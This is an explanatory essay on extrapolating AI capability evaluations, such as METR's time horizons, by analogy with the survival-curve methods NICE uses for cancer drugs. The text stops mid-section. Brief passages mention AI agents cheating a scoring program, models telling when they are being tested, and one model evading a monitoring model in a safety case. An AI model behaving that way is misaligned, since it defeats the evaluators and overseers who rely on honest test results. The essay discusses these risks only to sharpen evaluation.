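# Defending claims about AI behavior beyond the range where it was tested

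## What it means to go beyond the tested range

Extrapolation is prediction outside the range of the available observations. It is routine in the evaluation of AI models, the trained systems behind chatbots and software agents. Evaluators can run only a limited number of tests, on tasks of limited length and in settings they built for the purpose, but the people who rely on the results want to know about longer tasks, next year's systems and billions of conversations. Health agencies have faced the same problem for longer. They often have to decide whether to pay for a cancer drug while many of the patients in the trial are still alive, and the drug's value depends on how long those patients live after the trial ends. The statisticians who advise these agencies have developed a vocabulary for this problem, and much of it also applies to AI.

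The tested range is the set of task lengths, model sizes, numbers of uses and conditions for which observations exist. A statistical model is a formula fitted to data, such as a curve of success against task length, and is separate from the AI model whose results it describes.

### One claim, observed and assumed

Someone might claim that an agent (an AI model that works through tasks by itself using software tools) will behave on week-long tasks as it did on two-hour tasks. The best-known evidence on task length comes from METR, a nonprofit that times skilled professionals on software, machine-learning and cybersecurity tasks, then gives AI models the same tasks. Its main measure, the 50% time horizon, is the task length at which a curve fitted to an AI model's results predicts success half the time. Task length here means human working time, so the measure reflects how hard the work is,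 not how long the AI model runs.

OpenAI's GPT-5 had a time horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that, in testing, the model succeeded every time on about a third of the tasks that take an expert between 90 minutes and three hours, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

Getting from there to a 40-hour working week requires assuming that success keeps changing with length as it did among the shorter tasks, and that a week-long task is like a two-hour task, only longer. The second assumption looks weaker. METR's tasks were self-contained, with clear instructions and automatic scoring. In a January note on the limits of its measure, METR (2026) pointed out that most months-long work requires collaboration. None of its tasks involved repeated exchanges with a person, so it thought there was no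 right answer to what a three-year horizon would mean. Claims about how an agent behaves can also concern more than success. If the claim is that the agent does not cheat the scoring program, the evidence is runs that reviewers checked for cheating, all on tasks of the tested lengths.

The tested range can change as new tests are developed. In May 2026, METR warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with the tasks it then had. In November, it published *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., 2026), which gives results from a suite with much longer tasks. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reported that recent AI models such as GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a work week. So a claim about success on week-long software tasks was an extrapolation in May but had some direct evidence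 by November. The same claim about month-long tasks is still an extrapolation.

### The directions in which a claim can leave the data

Extending a claim to tasks longer than any in the test suite assumes that the relationship between how long a task takes humans and how difficult it is for an AI model still holds. This relationship is uneven even within the suite. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Nguyen and Fithian (2026) reanalyzed METR's results for 26 AI models on 228 tasks and found that difficulty barely rises between 2 and 30 minutes, then climbs steadily. An AI model whose time horizon goes from 3 minutes to 30 has therefore improved much less than one that goes from 30 minutes to five hours, although both increases are tenfold. Beyond the longest task, difficulty could level off again or rise sharply.

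A forecast about later AI models depends on the assumed pace of improvement. In the release note for an earlier revision of its suite, METR (2026) put the long-run doubling time of the horizon at 196 days. If that trend continued unchanged, the horizon would reach one month of human work (167 hours) in 2030. Faisal reported a doubling time of 3.6 months in November. If the horizon is now about 40 hours, two more doublings would bring it to about 160 hours, which would happen in mid-2027 at the faster pace. The two forecasts differ by about three years only because they extend trends from different periods.

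Developers also use small AI models to predict how larger ones will perform. They train a series of small models, fit a formula relating the error in predicting text to the amount of computation in training, and then estimate the error of a model a hundred times bigger before training it. This assumes that the same formula holds across the whole range of sizes. Claims about behavior, such as refusing dangerous requests, also require the strong assumption that behavior depends on prediction error in some regular way.

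When an AI model will be used far more often than it was tested, even a perfect test record can leave room for many failures. Suppose an assistant gives no dangerous answer in 10,000 test conversations, and its developer wants to release it to a public that will have a billion conversations with it. Zero failures in *n* independent trials are compatible, at 95% confidence, with a failure rate as high as about 3/*n*. Here that is 3 in 10,000, or about 300,000 dangerous answers in a billion conversations. Even this bound holds only if the test conversations are a random sample of the real ones. Variety matters as much as number. METR estimated that measuring a time horizon at 99% reliability would take about 300 highly diverse tasks at each task length, since a narrower set could miss the kind of task the model fails at in use.

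New conditions are harder to place on a scale. Applying a result to them assumes that the differences between test and use don't affect it, and this assumption often fails. When METR applied its method to other kinds of work, time horizons for mathematics were similar to those for software, but those for operating a computer by sight were 40 to 100 times shorter. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, used figures from OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) to report that OpenAI's agents complete 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks unaided. The same agents fail 75% of complex coding tasks in inference, the running of trained AI models. Work that depends on judgment may be even further from the tested conditions. METR asked AI models to design new evaluations, and its staff found none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon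 Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Evaluation awareness, an AI model's ability to tell that it is being tested, may also make the test itself one of the conditions that affect the result.

Claims tend to go beyond the tested range in several ways at once, which makes it hard to tell which step failed. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, calculated that benchmark-based time horizons at 80% success are 33 times as long as those inside OpenAI and 41 times as long as those inside Google. But the benchmark horizons are themselves extrapolated from scores on a general capability index. Some of the gap may come from that conversion and some from the difference between benchmark tasks and office work, and the ratios alone cannot show how much comes from each.

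### Survival, hazard and censoring

Survival analysis is the branch of statistics that studies the time until an event. *Technical Support Document 26* (Oakley, Ren and colleagues, 2025) explains its main terms for clinicians who advise NICE, which appraises treatments for the health service in England. The survival function, S(t), is the probability that the event has not happened by time t. When the event is death, S(t) is the proportion of a group of patients still alive at t. The hazard is the rate at which the event happens at t among those who have reached t without it. Over a whole year, it is the chance that a person alive at the start of the year dies by the end.

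Their teaching example starts with 100 patients, of whom 50 are alive after one year. What the hazard is doing depends on the second year. (The figure of 35 below is only an illustration; any number above 25 would do.)

| Alive after year one | Alive after year two | Risk of death in year one | Risk of death in year two | Hazard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 25 | 50% | 50% | constant |
| 50 | 35 | 50% | 30% | falling |
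| 50 | 0 | 50% | 100% | rising |

In the bottom row, each person's risk of dying doubles in the second year, because fifty people die out of 100 in the first year and fifty out of the remaining fifty in the second. This is easy to miss because the same number die each year, so the survival curve is a straight line and suggests a steady rate. A falling hazard is also fairly common, for instance where the frailest patients die first and leave a hardier group behind.

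Now suppose the trial stops after year one. The investigators have a date of death for half the patients. They know only that the rest were still alive when observation stopped, which is called censoring. The three rows are identical up to that point. Monthly counts would help a little by showing whether the hazard was rising or falling, but they wouldn't show whether that trend would continue.

A similar issue arises when METR times people. If a professional gives up on a task after six hours, the attempt could be recorded as censored, meaning that the task takes more than six hours. METR excludes such attempts because it says people often failed for unrelated reasons, but it acknowledges that including them as censored data would increase its estimates of how long tasks take.

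### Why a good fit inside the range is not enough

The same terms describe an AI agent if task length replaces time and a fatal mistake replaces death. Suppose an agent succeeds on half of its two-hour tasks. If its hazard is constant, its chance of success halves with every additional two hours of task length. If the hazard falls as the task goes on, the chance of success declines more slowly. In one simple model, the *odds* of success halve each time the task length doubles.

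| Task length | Success, constant hazard | Success, falling hazard |
|---|---|---|
| 30 minutes | 84% | 80% |
| 1 hour | 71% | 67% |
| 2 hours | 50% | 50% |
| 40 hours | about 1 in a million | about 1 in 21 |

The two curves differ by at most five percentage points up to two hours, a gap that a suite of about two hundred tasks could easily miss. At 40 hours they differ by a factor of about fifty thousand. An evaluator who had tested only up to two hours could publish either curve in good faith.

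Earlier guidance for NICE, which Oakley and colleagues summarize, warned that survival curves almost indistinguishable within a trial can separate widely afterwards, because each implies a different course for the hazard. *survextrap* (2023), a paper that introduces software for this kind of extrapolation, gives an example. Three statistical models fitted five years of trial data about equally well but gave different results when extended to 20 years. They also scored similarly in cross-validation, which tests a model on data held back from the fitting. Those scores are less reassuring than they seem, because the held-back patients come from the same five years.

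### Sampling error and the form of the curve

A confidence interval shows only how far the estimate might move if the evaluators had drawn a different sample and fitted the same kind of curve. METR computes its intervals by repeatedly redrawing tasks and attempts at random from its own results and refitting the curve each time. For Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, the estimate was 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. The interval is wide, but it reflects only sampling error. Every refit used the same S-shaped curve, so the interval doesn't account for the possibility that the curve was the wrong one.

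In a March note on its modeling choices, METR (2026) fitted the results of a later AI model, Claude Opus 4.6, in eleven other ways. The 50% horizon varied by a factor of about 1.5 across the reasonable choices, less than the sampling error, which is often a factor of two in each direction. That horizon was about 12 hours, and the suite had some tasks of 20 hours or more, so the data still kept the fitted curves close to each other. At much longer horizons the data no longer constrain the curves this way, so the form of the curve matters. Adding more two-hour tasks would shrink the sampling error but do almost nothing to settle what happens at 200 hours.

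Trends that fit past data equally well can give very different forecasts. A reanalysis titled *(Updated) METR’s data can’t distinguish between trajectories* fitted four shapes of trend to METR's results and found that they matched the past equally well. It then used them to forecast when an AI model would reach a horizon of 125 years of human work. Steady exponential growth gave a central date of July 2032, with a 95% interval from June 2031 to October 2033. An accelerating curve gave December 2029, with an interval from July 2028 to March 2032. Each central date falls outside the other curve's interval. A third shape, which levels off, almost never reaches that horizon. One of METR's researchers reasonably objected that the data go back to 2019 and that some of the shapes would fit the early years badly, but a refit on all the data left the shapes about as hard to tell apart as before.

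A narrow interval may be a sign of a rigid assumption. *Diffusion piecewise exponential models for survival extrapolation using Piecewise Deterministic Monte Carlo* (2025) compared several methods for estimating average survival, and the log-normal curve, a standard choice in drug appraisals, produced the tightest intervals. Those intervals reflected only uncertainty about parameters estimated in the observed period. They did not account for the possibility that the hazard would change course later, so they understated the uncertainty about future survival.

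### What "conservative" means

Analysts who cannot determine the form of a curve often promise to err on the conservative side, but which side is conservative depends on the claim.

For a company deciding whether to give an agent some work, the more serious error is to overrate the agent. The conservative figure for Claude Opus 4.5 is then the bottom of the interval, 1 hour 49 minutes, and probably less, because some work is worth automating only at success rates of 98% or more. If a developer argues that the same model is safe because it could not carry out a cyberattack that takes an expert ten hours, the more serious error is to underrate it. The central estimate of 4 hours 49 minutes is below ten hours, but the top of the interval is over 20 hours, and the argument fails if that figure is right. A 50% threshold is also too high for this purpose, since an attacker can try again. In the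 two-curve example above, the company should plan on one success in a million at 40 hours, while the safety analyst should plan on one in 21, which gives better than even odds of at least one success in fifteen independent attempts.

Whether a method is cautious therefore depends on the claim it is used to support. The alternative curves in METR's March note lowered the 50% horizons of recent AI models by up to 35% and raised the 80% horizons by up to 100%, so even the choice of success rate can change which curve is more cautious. Poor tools or too small a computing budget during a test make an AI model look weaker than it is. That matters little to a buyer, but a claim that the model is too weak to be dangerous may rest entirely on this apparent weakness. Unusually tidy test tasks have the opposite effect, making the model look stronger than it is.

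Safety claims can also concern what an AI model *will* do, not only what it can do. A cautious evaluator then assumes a high rate of misconduct and, without evidence to the contrary, a hazard that rises as tasks get longer. Some arguments need both low and high estimates. If a safety case (a structured written argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use) relies on one AI model to catch another's misconduct, its writer should use a low estimate of the monitor's skill and a high estimate of the other model's skill at evading it, even if both models come from the same developer and both estimates come from the same test suite.

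## How health agencies extend survival curves past the end of a trial

NICE has to judge what a drug is worth over patients' whole lives, but few trials run that long. *Extrapolating Parametric Survival Models in Health Technology Assessment* (Gallacher, Kimani and Stallard, 2020) cites a review of the 2017 cancer appraisals. On average, the companies' economic models covered 31 years, about 15 times the patients' median follow-up, so the decisions depended largely on survival that nobody had yet observed.

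### From a short trial to a lifetime average

NICE measures benefit in quality-adjusted life years (QALYs), which are years of life weighted by the patient's quality of life. It divides a new drug's extra cost by the extra QALYs patients gain, and usually recommends the drug if the result falls below a threshold. Suppose a drug costs £40,000 more per patient than the existing treatment. The cost per QALY is £20,000 if each patient gains two QALYs, but £40,000 if each gains only one. The trial data may be consistent with either gain, because the difference depends on how long patients live after the trial ends.

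The calculation needs average survival, not the median, because the health service pays for every patient and the few who live longest can account for much of the benefit. The average equals the area under the survival curve, and a trial shows only part of that area. Latimer (2011), in *Survival Analysis for Economic Evaluations Alongside Clinical Trials*, gives an example with 40 weeks of follow-up. At week 40, the disease had not progressed in about 45% of the treated patients and 20% of the controls. Analysts can measure the area up to that point directly, but they have to estimate the rest from a fitted curve.

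Some companies have tried to avoid extrapolating. In the appraisal of pemetrexed for mesothelioma, a cancer of the lining of the lungs, the manufacturer argued unsuccessfully for using median survival because calculating the average required an uncertain extrapolation. Latimer replies that an economic model exists partly to describe that uncertainty, and that the decision depends on the average. Counting only the survival seen in the trial is also an assumption, since it values every later month at zero, and it probably understates the benefit of a drug that prolongs life.

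The choice of curve can greatly change the estimate of average survival. In *Extrapolating empirical long-term survival data* (2023), Bakker, Thielen and colleagues fitted a range of curves to data from a Dutch trial in multiple myeloma, a blood cancer. Using at most three years of follow-up, they estimated average survival in one arm at anywhere from 5 to 22.5 years, depending on the curve. Patients in that arm had a mean age of 74, so the highest estimate implies that they would live to about 96 on average.

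Much smaller differences also matter. Bullement, Willis and colleagues calculated that underestimating average survival by one month would raise one cancer drug's estimated cost per quality-adjusted life year by about £1,000 (*Evaluation of survival extrapolation in immuno-oncology using multiple pre-planned data cuts*, 2020).

### The standard curves

An analyst extends a survival curve by fitting a formula to the trial data and calculating its later values. Each formula limits how the hazard can change over time. Latimer's guidance, which NICE's Decision Support Unit published as Technical Support Document 14, lists six standard formulas. These are the four simplest to write down:

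| Curve | Survival, S(t) | Hazard at time t | Shape of the hazard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential | exp(−λt) | λ | constant |
| Weibull | exp(−λt^γ) | λγt^(γ−1) | rises if γ > 1, falls if γ < 1 |
| Gompertz | exp[(λ/θ)(1 − e^(θt))] | λe^(θt) | rises if θ > 0, falls if θ < 0 |
| Log-logistic | 1/(1 + e^θ·t^κ) | e^θ·κt^(κ−1)/(1 + e^θ·t^κ) | falls if κ ≤ 1, rises and then falls if κ > 1 |

The Greek letters are constants that the analyst estimates from the data. θ sets the shape of the Gompertz curve but the overall level of the log-logistic curve. The other two standard curves are the log-normal, which behaves much like the log-logistic, and the generalized gamma, a three-parameter formula that includes the exponential, Weibull and log-normal as special cases.

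The formulas differ most in their tails. A log-logistic curve falls towards zero so slowly that it often leaves some patients alive at implausible ages. A Gompertz curve with a falling hazard levels off at exp(λ/θ), so a fixed share of patients never die. Both can still fit three years of data well.

### Choosing a curve

Latimer's procedure starts with a plot of the hazard seen in the trial. The usual version uses the cumulative hazard, −ln S(t), and plots its logarithm against the logarithm of time. For a Weibull curve, this gives

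ln[−ln S(t)] = ln λ + γ ln t,

which is a straight line with slope γ. A slope of one means a constant hazard, so the exponential may be suitable. Variations on the plot test the other formulas. If the lines for the treated and control patients are parallel, the ratio between their hazards is constant. If the lines bend, a single standard curve may not be enough.

In the 40-week example, both lines change slope at about week five. After that, the slope for the treated patients is below one, which means their hazard was falling, so an exponential curve is unlikely to fit their data. Some of the change at week five could have come from the schedule of checkups, because doctors checked for progression only every six weeks.

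The analyst then fits the curves that remain, normally using the same type for both groups. Using a Weibull for one group and a log-normal for the other would itself make their projected survival differ, so Latimer asks for strong evidence to justify this. The analyst also has to decide how long the drug's advantage lasts. Under the guidance, the analyst should model at least three scenarios, in which the advantage stops when the trial ends, fades over time or lasts for life. This choice is often contentious. In an appraisal of imatinib for leukaemia, the manufacturer assumed the effect disappeared after a year, while the independent assessors assumed it lasted throughout the chronic phase of the disease.

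Two scores help to compare how well the curves fit, the Akaike information criterion (AIC) and the Bayesian information criterion (BIC):

AIC = 2k − 2 ln L

BIC = k ln n − 2 ln L

Here L is the likelihood, or how probable the observed data are under the fitted curve, k is the number of parameters, and n is usually the number of patients. Lower scores are better. Extra parameters can improve the fit just by matching noise, so both scores add a penalty for each parameter. In a trial of 88 patients, each parameter adds 2 points to AIC and about 4.5 to BIC, so BIC favors simpler curves more strongly than AIC does.

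Both scores measure fit only within the observed period, and they depend mostly on the early part of it, where most of the deaths occur. If nearly all the patients have died by the end of the trial, Latimer accepts choosing a curve from the scores and hazard plots alone. Otherwise the analyst has to show that the part of the curve beyond the trial is plausible.

The best check is usually outside data. If 10% of similar patients in a registry survive for five years, a curve that predicts 0% or 40% is probably wrong. In the mesothelioma appraisal, the assessors rejected the exponential curve in favor of a Weibull because an American cancer registry showed that a small proportion of patients lived for a long time. Clinicians can also say what survival they expect, and Oakley and colleagues describe a formal way to collect their judgments.

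Finally, the analyst picks a main curve and repeats the economic analysis with the other plausible ones. The analyst can also average over them. Sometimes the disputed part of the curve turns out not to affect the decision. In an appraisal of rituximab for follicular lymphoma, the trial data were so incomplete that the manufacturer estimated survival from a registry. Its analysis implied that 79% of the extra time before the disease progressed became extra life, which the trial had not shown. When the assessors assumed that none of it did, the drug still cost less than £20,000 per QALY, so the committee could recommend it with more confidence.

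### Splines, cure models and deaths from other causes

The hazard among cancer patients can change direction several times. Trials admit people who are fit enough for treatment, so few die at first. The hazard rises as the disease advances, then falls once the sickest patients have died. Many years later it rises again because the survivors are old. None of the six standard curves allows the hazard to change direction more than once. *Flexible Methods for Survival Analysis* (Rutherford, Lambert and colleagues, 2020), published as Technical Support Document 21, covers such cases.

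One option is a spline, a smooth curve made of pieces that meet at points called knots. It replaces the straight line ln λ + γ ln t in the Weibull plot, so the fitted hazard can bend where the data do. With enough knots, a spline will follow almost any trial closely. But after the last knot the line is straight again, and the extrapolation continues the trend from the final months of the trial. Few patients are left by then, so a handful of deaths can determine the projected survival for the next 30 years.

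Another improvement is to model deaths from other causes separately. National life tables give the death rate for people of each age and sex. The analyst estimates only the excess hazard due to the disease and adds it to the rate in the life table:

hazard of the patients = hazard in the general population + excess hazard.

Early on, the disease causes most deaths. Among patients who survive it, the hazard eventually rises with old age. No trial lasts long enough to show this rise, so agencies take it from the life table. They can also check any curve against the life table. If the extrapolated hazard of cancer patients falls below that of healthy people of the same age, the curve is almost certainly wrong.

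A cure model goes further and assumes that the excess hazard disappears in some patients. If π is the proportion cured, S*(t) is survival in the general population and S_u(t) describes deaths from the disease among the uncured, then

S(t) = S*(t)[π + (1 − π)S_u(t)].

"Cured" patients here are a group whose death rate has returned to normal. The formula gives the size of this group but can't identify its members. Estimating π requires many patients still under observation after the disease has stopped killing people, and most trials have few. With so few, different formulas for the uncured patients can give very different cure rates from the same data. Rutherford and colleagues therefore recommend a spline with population mortality when a cure is in doubt.

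### How much of the curve the trial had observed

Researchers can test these methods against a known answer by simulating trials. Gallacher and colleagues took four cancer trials that had been pivotal in NICE appraisals and fitted an exponential, a Weibull and a generalized gamma curve to each. They simulated 10,000 trials from each of the 12 fitted curves, treating that curve as the truth. Each simulated trial had about as much follow-up as the real one. They then fitted eight types of curve to every simulated trial, selected the one with the lowest AIC or BIC, and compared its average survival with the true average over the period the appraisal had covered.

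The table gives the percentage of estimates that came within 10% of the truth for two of the trials. The pembrolizumab trial was mature, since about four-fifths of patients had died or seen their cancer progress. In the pertuzumab trial, which measured survival free of invasive disease, only 7% of patients had had a recurrence or died.

| Trial | True curve | Curve with lowest AIC | Curve with lowest BIC | True type of curve every time |
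|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pembrolizumab | Exponential | 77% | 84% | 86% |
| Pembrolizumab | Weibull | 60% | 66% | 76% |
| Pembrolizumab | Generalized gamma | 25% | 26% | 26% |
| Pertuzumab | Exponential | 67% | 93% | 99% |
| Pertuzumab | Weibull | 23% | 25% | 60% |
| Pertuzumab | Generalized gamma | 18% | 15% | 20% |

The pertuzumab results show why BIC's high success rate when the hazard is constant is not very reassuring. The exponential had the lowest BIC in 94% of simulations when it was the true curve, and in 86% when the true curve was a generalized gamma. With so few events, BIC mostly favored the formula with the fewest parameters, which was correct only when the true curve was that simple.

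The generalized gamma results for pembrolizumab are more worrying. An analyst who chose the curve with the lowest AIC would have picked the correct type in 94% of simulations, yet only about a quarter of the estimates were within 10% of the truth. The data did not determine the curve's parameters well enough to predict the tail.

When the researchers let every simulated patient reach an event, choosing a curve by either score gave almost unbiased averages, so missing follow-up had caused most of the bias. Their test was harsher than a real appraisal because they did not discard implausible curves, but it was easier in one respect because the true curve was always among the candidates.

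Bakker and colleagues ran a similar test on long-term records of 1,853 people with multiple myeloma, in six groups drawn from the Dutch trial and from national registries. They hid the data after a cutoff, fitted standard curves and splines to the rest, and compared the extrapolations with actual survival over 8 to 14 years. Errors were large when the cutoff was three years after enrollment began. They fell most when the cutoff moved beyond six years, and were low in every group with a cutoff of eight years or more. Moving the cutoff from three years to six reduced the proportion of censored patients from 73% to 38% in one arm of the trial and from 77% to 48% in the other.

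Some of this improvement occurs because less of the average depends on the extrapolation when follow-up is longer, so the total error shrinks even if the extrapolated part is no better. When Bakker and colleagues scored only the period after the cutoff, the error fell much less. Some curves were still considerably wrong when only 30–40% of the patients were censored. An evaluator who has seen most of a curve can trust its average more, but should be careful about using it to describe the remaining patients.

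Neither standard curves nor splines performed clearly better. In the trial data, the curve with the lowest BIC nearly always gave a more accurate average than the one with the lowest AIC or the best visual fit. But it was usually an exponential whose hazard was too high in some months and too low in others, and these errors partly cancelled in the average. Gallacher and colleagues point out that such errors can still distort an economic analysis, because NICE discounts later benefits and older patients have a lower quality of life.

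### When the hazard changes after the data end

Bullement and colleagues studied JAVELIN Merkel 200, a trial of avelumab in 88 patients with metastatic Merkel cell carcinoma, a rare skin cancer. Avelumab is an immunotherapy, a drug that helps the immune system attack the cancer. Some patients who respond to such drugs live for years, so doctors expected the survival curve to flatten. The investigators published results at several planned points, when every patient had at least 12, 18, 24 and 36 months of follow-up. Bullement and colleagues could therefore check each early extrapolation against later data from the same patients.

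The hazard rose and then fell, which ruled out the exponential, Weibull and Gompertz curves at the start. Of the remaining curves, the log-normal had the lowest AIC and BIC at both 12 and 18 months. The table compares its three-year survival predictions with those of a spline with one internal knot. Actual survival at three years was 32.1%.

| Minimum follow-up | Log-normal prediction | Spline prediction | AIC of the log-normal minus AIC of the spline |
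|---|---|---|---|
| 12 months | 21.9% | 25.5% | −1.6 |
| 18 months | 23.4% | 27.0% | −0.8 |
| 24 months | 26.1% | 30.1% | +1.5 |

At 12 months, the curve with the best scores was too low by about ten percentage points. It had matched survival at one year to within a point, so the fit did not reveal the problem. The spline was also too low, but by less. Bullement and colleagues cite a rule of thumb that a difference in AIC of two points or less is no reason to reject the curve with the higher AIC. By that rule, the early data did not settle the choice, and the expectation of a plateau was a legitimate reason to prefer the spline.

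This finding should be read with some caution, because some of the researchers worked for the maker of avelumab, which benefits from higher survival estimates, and they identified the better curve after they knew the outcome. Even so, every curve they fitted to the first three data cuts underestimated three-year survival. Such an error helps a health service avoid overpaying, but it could also lead to patients losing access to an effective drug.

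NICE had faced the same problem with ipilimumab, an earlier immunotherapy for advanced melanoma. Standard curves are poorly suited to a drug when many patients on it die quickly and a minority live for years. Suppose, for example, that 20% of patients never die of their melanoma, the other 80% have a constant 59% risk of dying each year, and nobody dies of anything else. An analyst then draws three standard curves through the true survival figures for years one and three.

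| | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True survival | 53% | 33% | 25% | 20% |
| Weibull | 53% | 35% | 25% | 4% |
| Log-logistic | 53% | 34% | 25% | 9% |
| Gompertz | 53% | 34% | 25% | 14% |

For the first three years, the curves stay within about two percentage points of true survival, and researchers could hardly tell them apart with a trial of a few hundred patients. By year ten, the Weibull curve predicts only a fifth as many long-term survivors as there really are. The Gompertz curve does best because it can level off, but it levels off too low. The observed deaths are mostly among patients who die early, and a single smooth formula applies their pattern of risk to everyone else.

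According to Rutherford and colleagues, the company that submitted ipilimumab to NICE used the observed survival for the first 18 months, a Gompertz curve after that, and death rates from a melanoma registry from year six onwards. One weakness of this approach is that the company had to choose the joining points. Another is that a curve fitted only to the later part of a trial is based on fewer patients. In one simulated example, Rutherford and colleagues fitted separate Weibull curves to three parts of a trial. Together the curves matched the observed data reasonably well, but the last one extrapolated badly.

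The registry was probably the most valuable part of the ipilimumab analysis. Even before immunotherapy, some people with advanced melanoma lived for a long time, with estimates of ten-year survival ranging from 7% to 20% depending on where the cancer had spread. By contrast, patients whose Merkel cell carcinoma had spread to distant organs typically survived for about five months on second-line chemotherapy, and the avelumab analysis had no outside data on what might happen to those who responded to an immunotherapy.

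### What outside data can fix

Rutherford and colleagues tested the effect of population mortality by simulating 1,000 trials in each of 32 scenarios. The simulated patients averaged 60 years old, and the trials lasted three years. The scenarios differed in sample size, survival, how much patients varied and the shape of the hazard. Most standard curves accurately estimated average survival within the three years, but many were badly wrong over a lifetime.

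In one simulated trial, the log-normal had the lowest AIC (lower is better), but it and the curve with the second-lowest AIC gave the worst extrapolations. The Weibull had the highest AIC and came closest to the truth, though still not very close. All the fitted hazards were falling at year three and kept falling, while the true hazard began to rise at about year 12 as the survivors aged. The fitted curves eventually gave cancer patients a lower death rate than healthy people, which would have been reason enough to reject them all without knowing the true curve. Adding English death rates to a spline brought its extrapolation close to the true curve. Even Finnish rates from an earlier year, which were too high and made estimated survival slightly too low, gave a clearly better result than ignoring other causes of death.

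Including population mortality helped much less where the hazard from the disease itself changed after year three. In another simulated trial, splines with and without population mortality both underestimated survival. The researchers then extended the follow-up to five years, long enough to capture the change. The spline with population mortality then performed well, because population mortality made the hazard rise again. The spline without it got worse, because it continued the newly observed fall in the hazard for decades and so overestimated survival.

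The accuracy of cure models depended even more on the right assumption. They had the smallest errors when some patients were cured and patients otherwise varied little, but they were often substantially wrong when no patients were cured. They fitted the three years of data reasonably well in both cases.

Outside data cannot remove sampling error. Rutherford and colleagues simulated ten trials of 100 patients each from the same underlying survival curve, then applied the same population death rates after year three. Estimated average survival still ranged from 9.3 to 11.3 years because the trials differed by chance in how many patients were alive at year three and how old they were.

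A registry of past patients also provides little evidence about a new drug, because nobody in it has taken the drug. It can support the curve for the control group, but extending the curve for the treated group still requires an assumption about how long the benefit lasts. Evaluators of AI agents are in an even weaker position because they have no equivalent of a life table, which gives a hazard that is sure to apply to every patient eventually.

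### How far companies have followed the guidance

Latimer wrote the 2011 guidance after reviewing 45 NICE cancer appraisals completed by the end of 2009. In 32 of them, analysts had used fitted curves to extrapolate. They gave some justification for their choice of method in 22 of those, but it was often brief and never complete. Many had fitted only one curve and accepted it because it ran close to the data. Only the assessors of the mesothelioma drug had used outside data to choose between curves.

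Practice has improved since then, but mainly in checking how well models fit the trial data, the step that matters least for the tail. The review of 2017 that Gallacher and colleagues cite found that all 28 cancer appraisals used AIC or BIC. Rutherford and colleagues cite a review of appraisals from 2011 to 2017 in which only a minority built population mortality or registry data into their survival models. The documents are advice, not formal NICE policy, so an appraisal can go ahead without these steps.

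More complex methods have also led to new mistakes. In an appraisal of the lung cancer drug nivolumab, the company fitted a spline with two knots. The company, the independent reviewers and the NICE committee all took this to mean that the patients fell into three distinct groups. Rutherford and colleagues point out that a spline doesn't imply distinct groups, because the knots only allow the hazard curve to bend.

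Short follow-up remains the more basic problem. *Prevalence of Immature Survival Data for Anti-Cancer Drugs* (Gibbons and Latimer, 2024) reports that 41% of NICE's decisions on single cancer drugs between 2015 and 2017 relied on immature survival data. In some such cases, NICE can recommend a drug provisionally, and the health service pays for it through the Cancer Drugs Fund while the trial continues. NICE can then check the extrapolated curve against later data from the trial.

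## Predicting success on tasks longer than those tested

METR calculates its time horizons from a log-logistic curve, one of the six standard curves in the guidance for NICE, with task length in place of time. METR borrowed the idea from educational testing, where similar curves relate a student's chance of answering a question correctly to the question's difficulty. But anyone who uses the curve to predict success on a longer task has the same problem as an analyst with an unfinished trial, because other curves fit the same results about as well.

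### How METR estimates a time horizon

The professionals METR times work as quickly as they can, generally with the same instructions and tools as the AI agents. METR takes the geometric mean of the successful times on each task, so a task that takes one person an hour and another four hours counts as two hours long. These professionals are new to the project, so METR suggests thinking of a two-hour task as two hours' work for a new hire or a freelancer. Someone who already knew the code might finish much sooner.

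Nguyen and Fithian report that METR had no usable timing for 29% of its 228 tasks and relied on an expert's estimate instead. In January 2026, METR had timed people on only 5 of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more, so an extrapolation to longer tasks starts from lengths that are mostly estimates. METR found in its March note that about 80% of such estimates fall within a factor of four of the true length.

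The AI model then attempts each task, usually in six to eight independent runs, inside software that gives it tools and limits its time and computing budget. Reviewers check suspicious runs for cheating. Each run is scored as a pass or a fail. For tasks with a continuous score, METR sets the pass mark at a human level of performance. For its eight-hour machine-learning research tasks, the pass mark is the average score of people who worked for seven to nine hours, according to METR's original paper, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025).

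Finally, METR fits a logistic curve to the results:

ln[p/(1 − p)] = β(ln h − ln t)

Here p is the AI model's chance of success on a task that takes people time t, h is the model's 50% horizon, and β determines how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the right-hand side is zero and p is one half. METR chooses the h and β that make the observed passes and failures most probable, giving less weight to each task from a large family of similar tasks.

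### The logistic fit as a survival curve

Taking exponentials of both sides gives p/(1 − p) = (h/t)^β, and solving for p gives

p = 1/[1 + (t/h)^β].

This is the log-logistic survival function, with β as the shape parameter. Ord (2025) pointed out in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* that the curve looks like an ordinary logistic curve only because METR plots task length on a logarithmic scale.

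The formula also gives the task length at which the AI model succeeds with any other probability p, which is h(1/p − 1)^(1/β). The 80% horizon is therefore h(1/4)^(1/β). For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, METR's original estimates were 59 minutes at 50% and 15 minutes at 80%. The ratio is about four, so β was about one. When β is one or less, the hazard of a log-logistic curve always falls as task length increases. METR's curve for this AI model therefore already implied a falling hazard, if it makes sense to read it as a survival curve.

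Because a single β covers the whole range, results on very easy tasks affect predictions for very hard ones. The logistic curve assigns almost no probability to failure on the shortest tasks, but AI models do occasionally fail them, and a few such failures are enough to flatten the whole curve. In its March note, METR tested this by changing every result for Claude Opus 4.6 on tasks under 15 minutes to a success. Although this improved the model's record, its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, while its 80% horizon nearly doubled, to over two hours. Until March 2026, a mistake in METR's software also flattened the curve by penalizing steep slopes. Correcting it lowered the 50% horizons of recent AI models by up to 20%.

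### A half-life for AI agents

Ord, a researcher at Oxford, proposed a simpler curve with a constant hazard:

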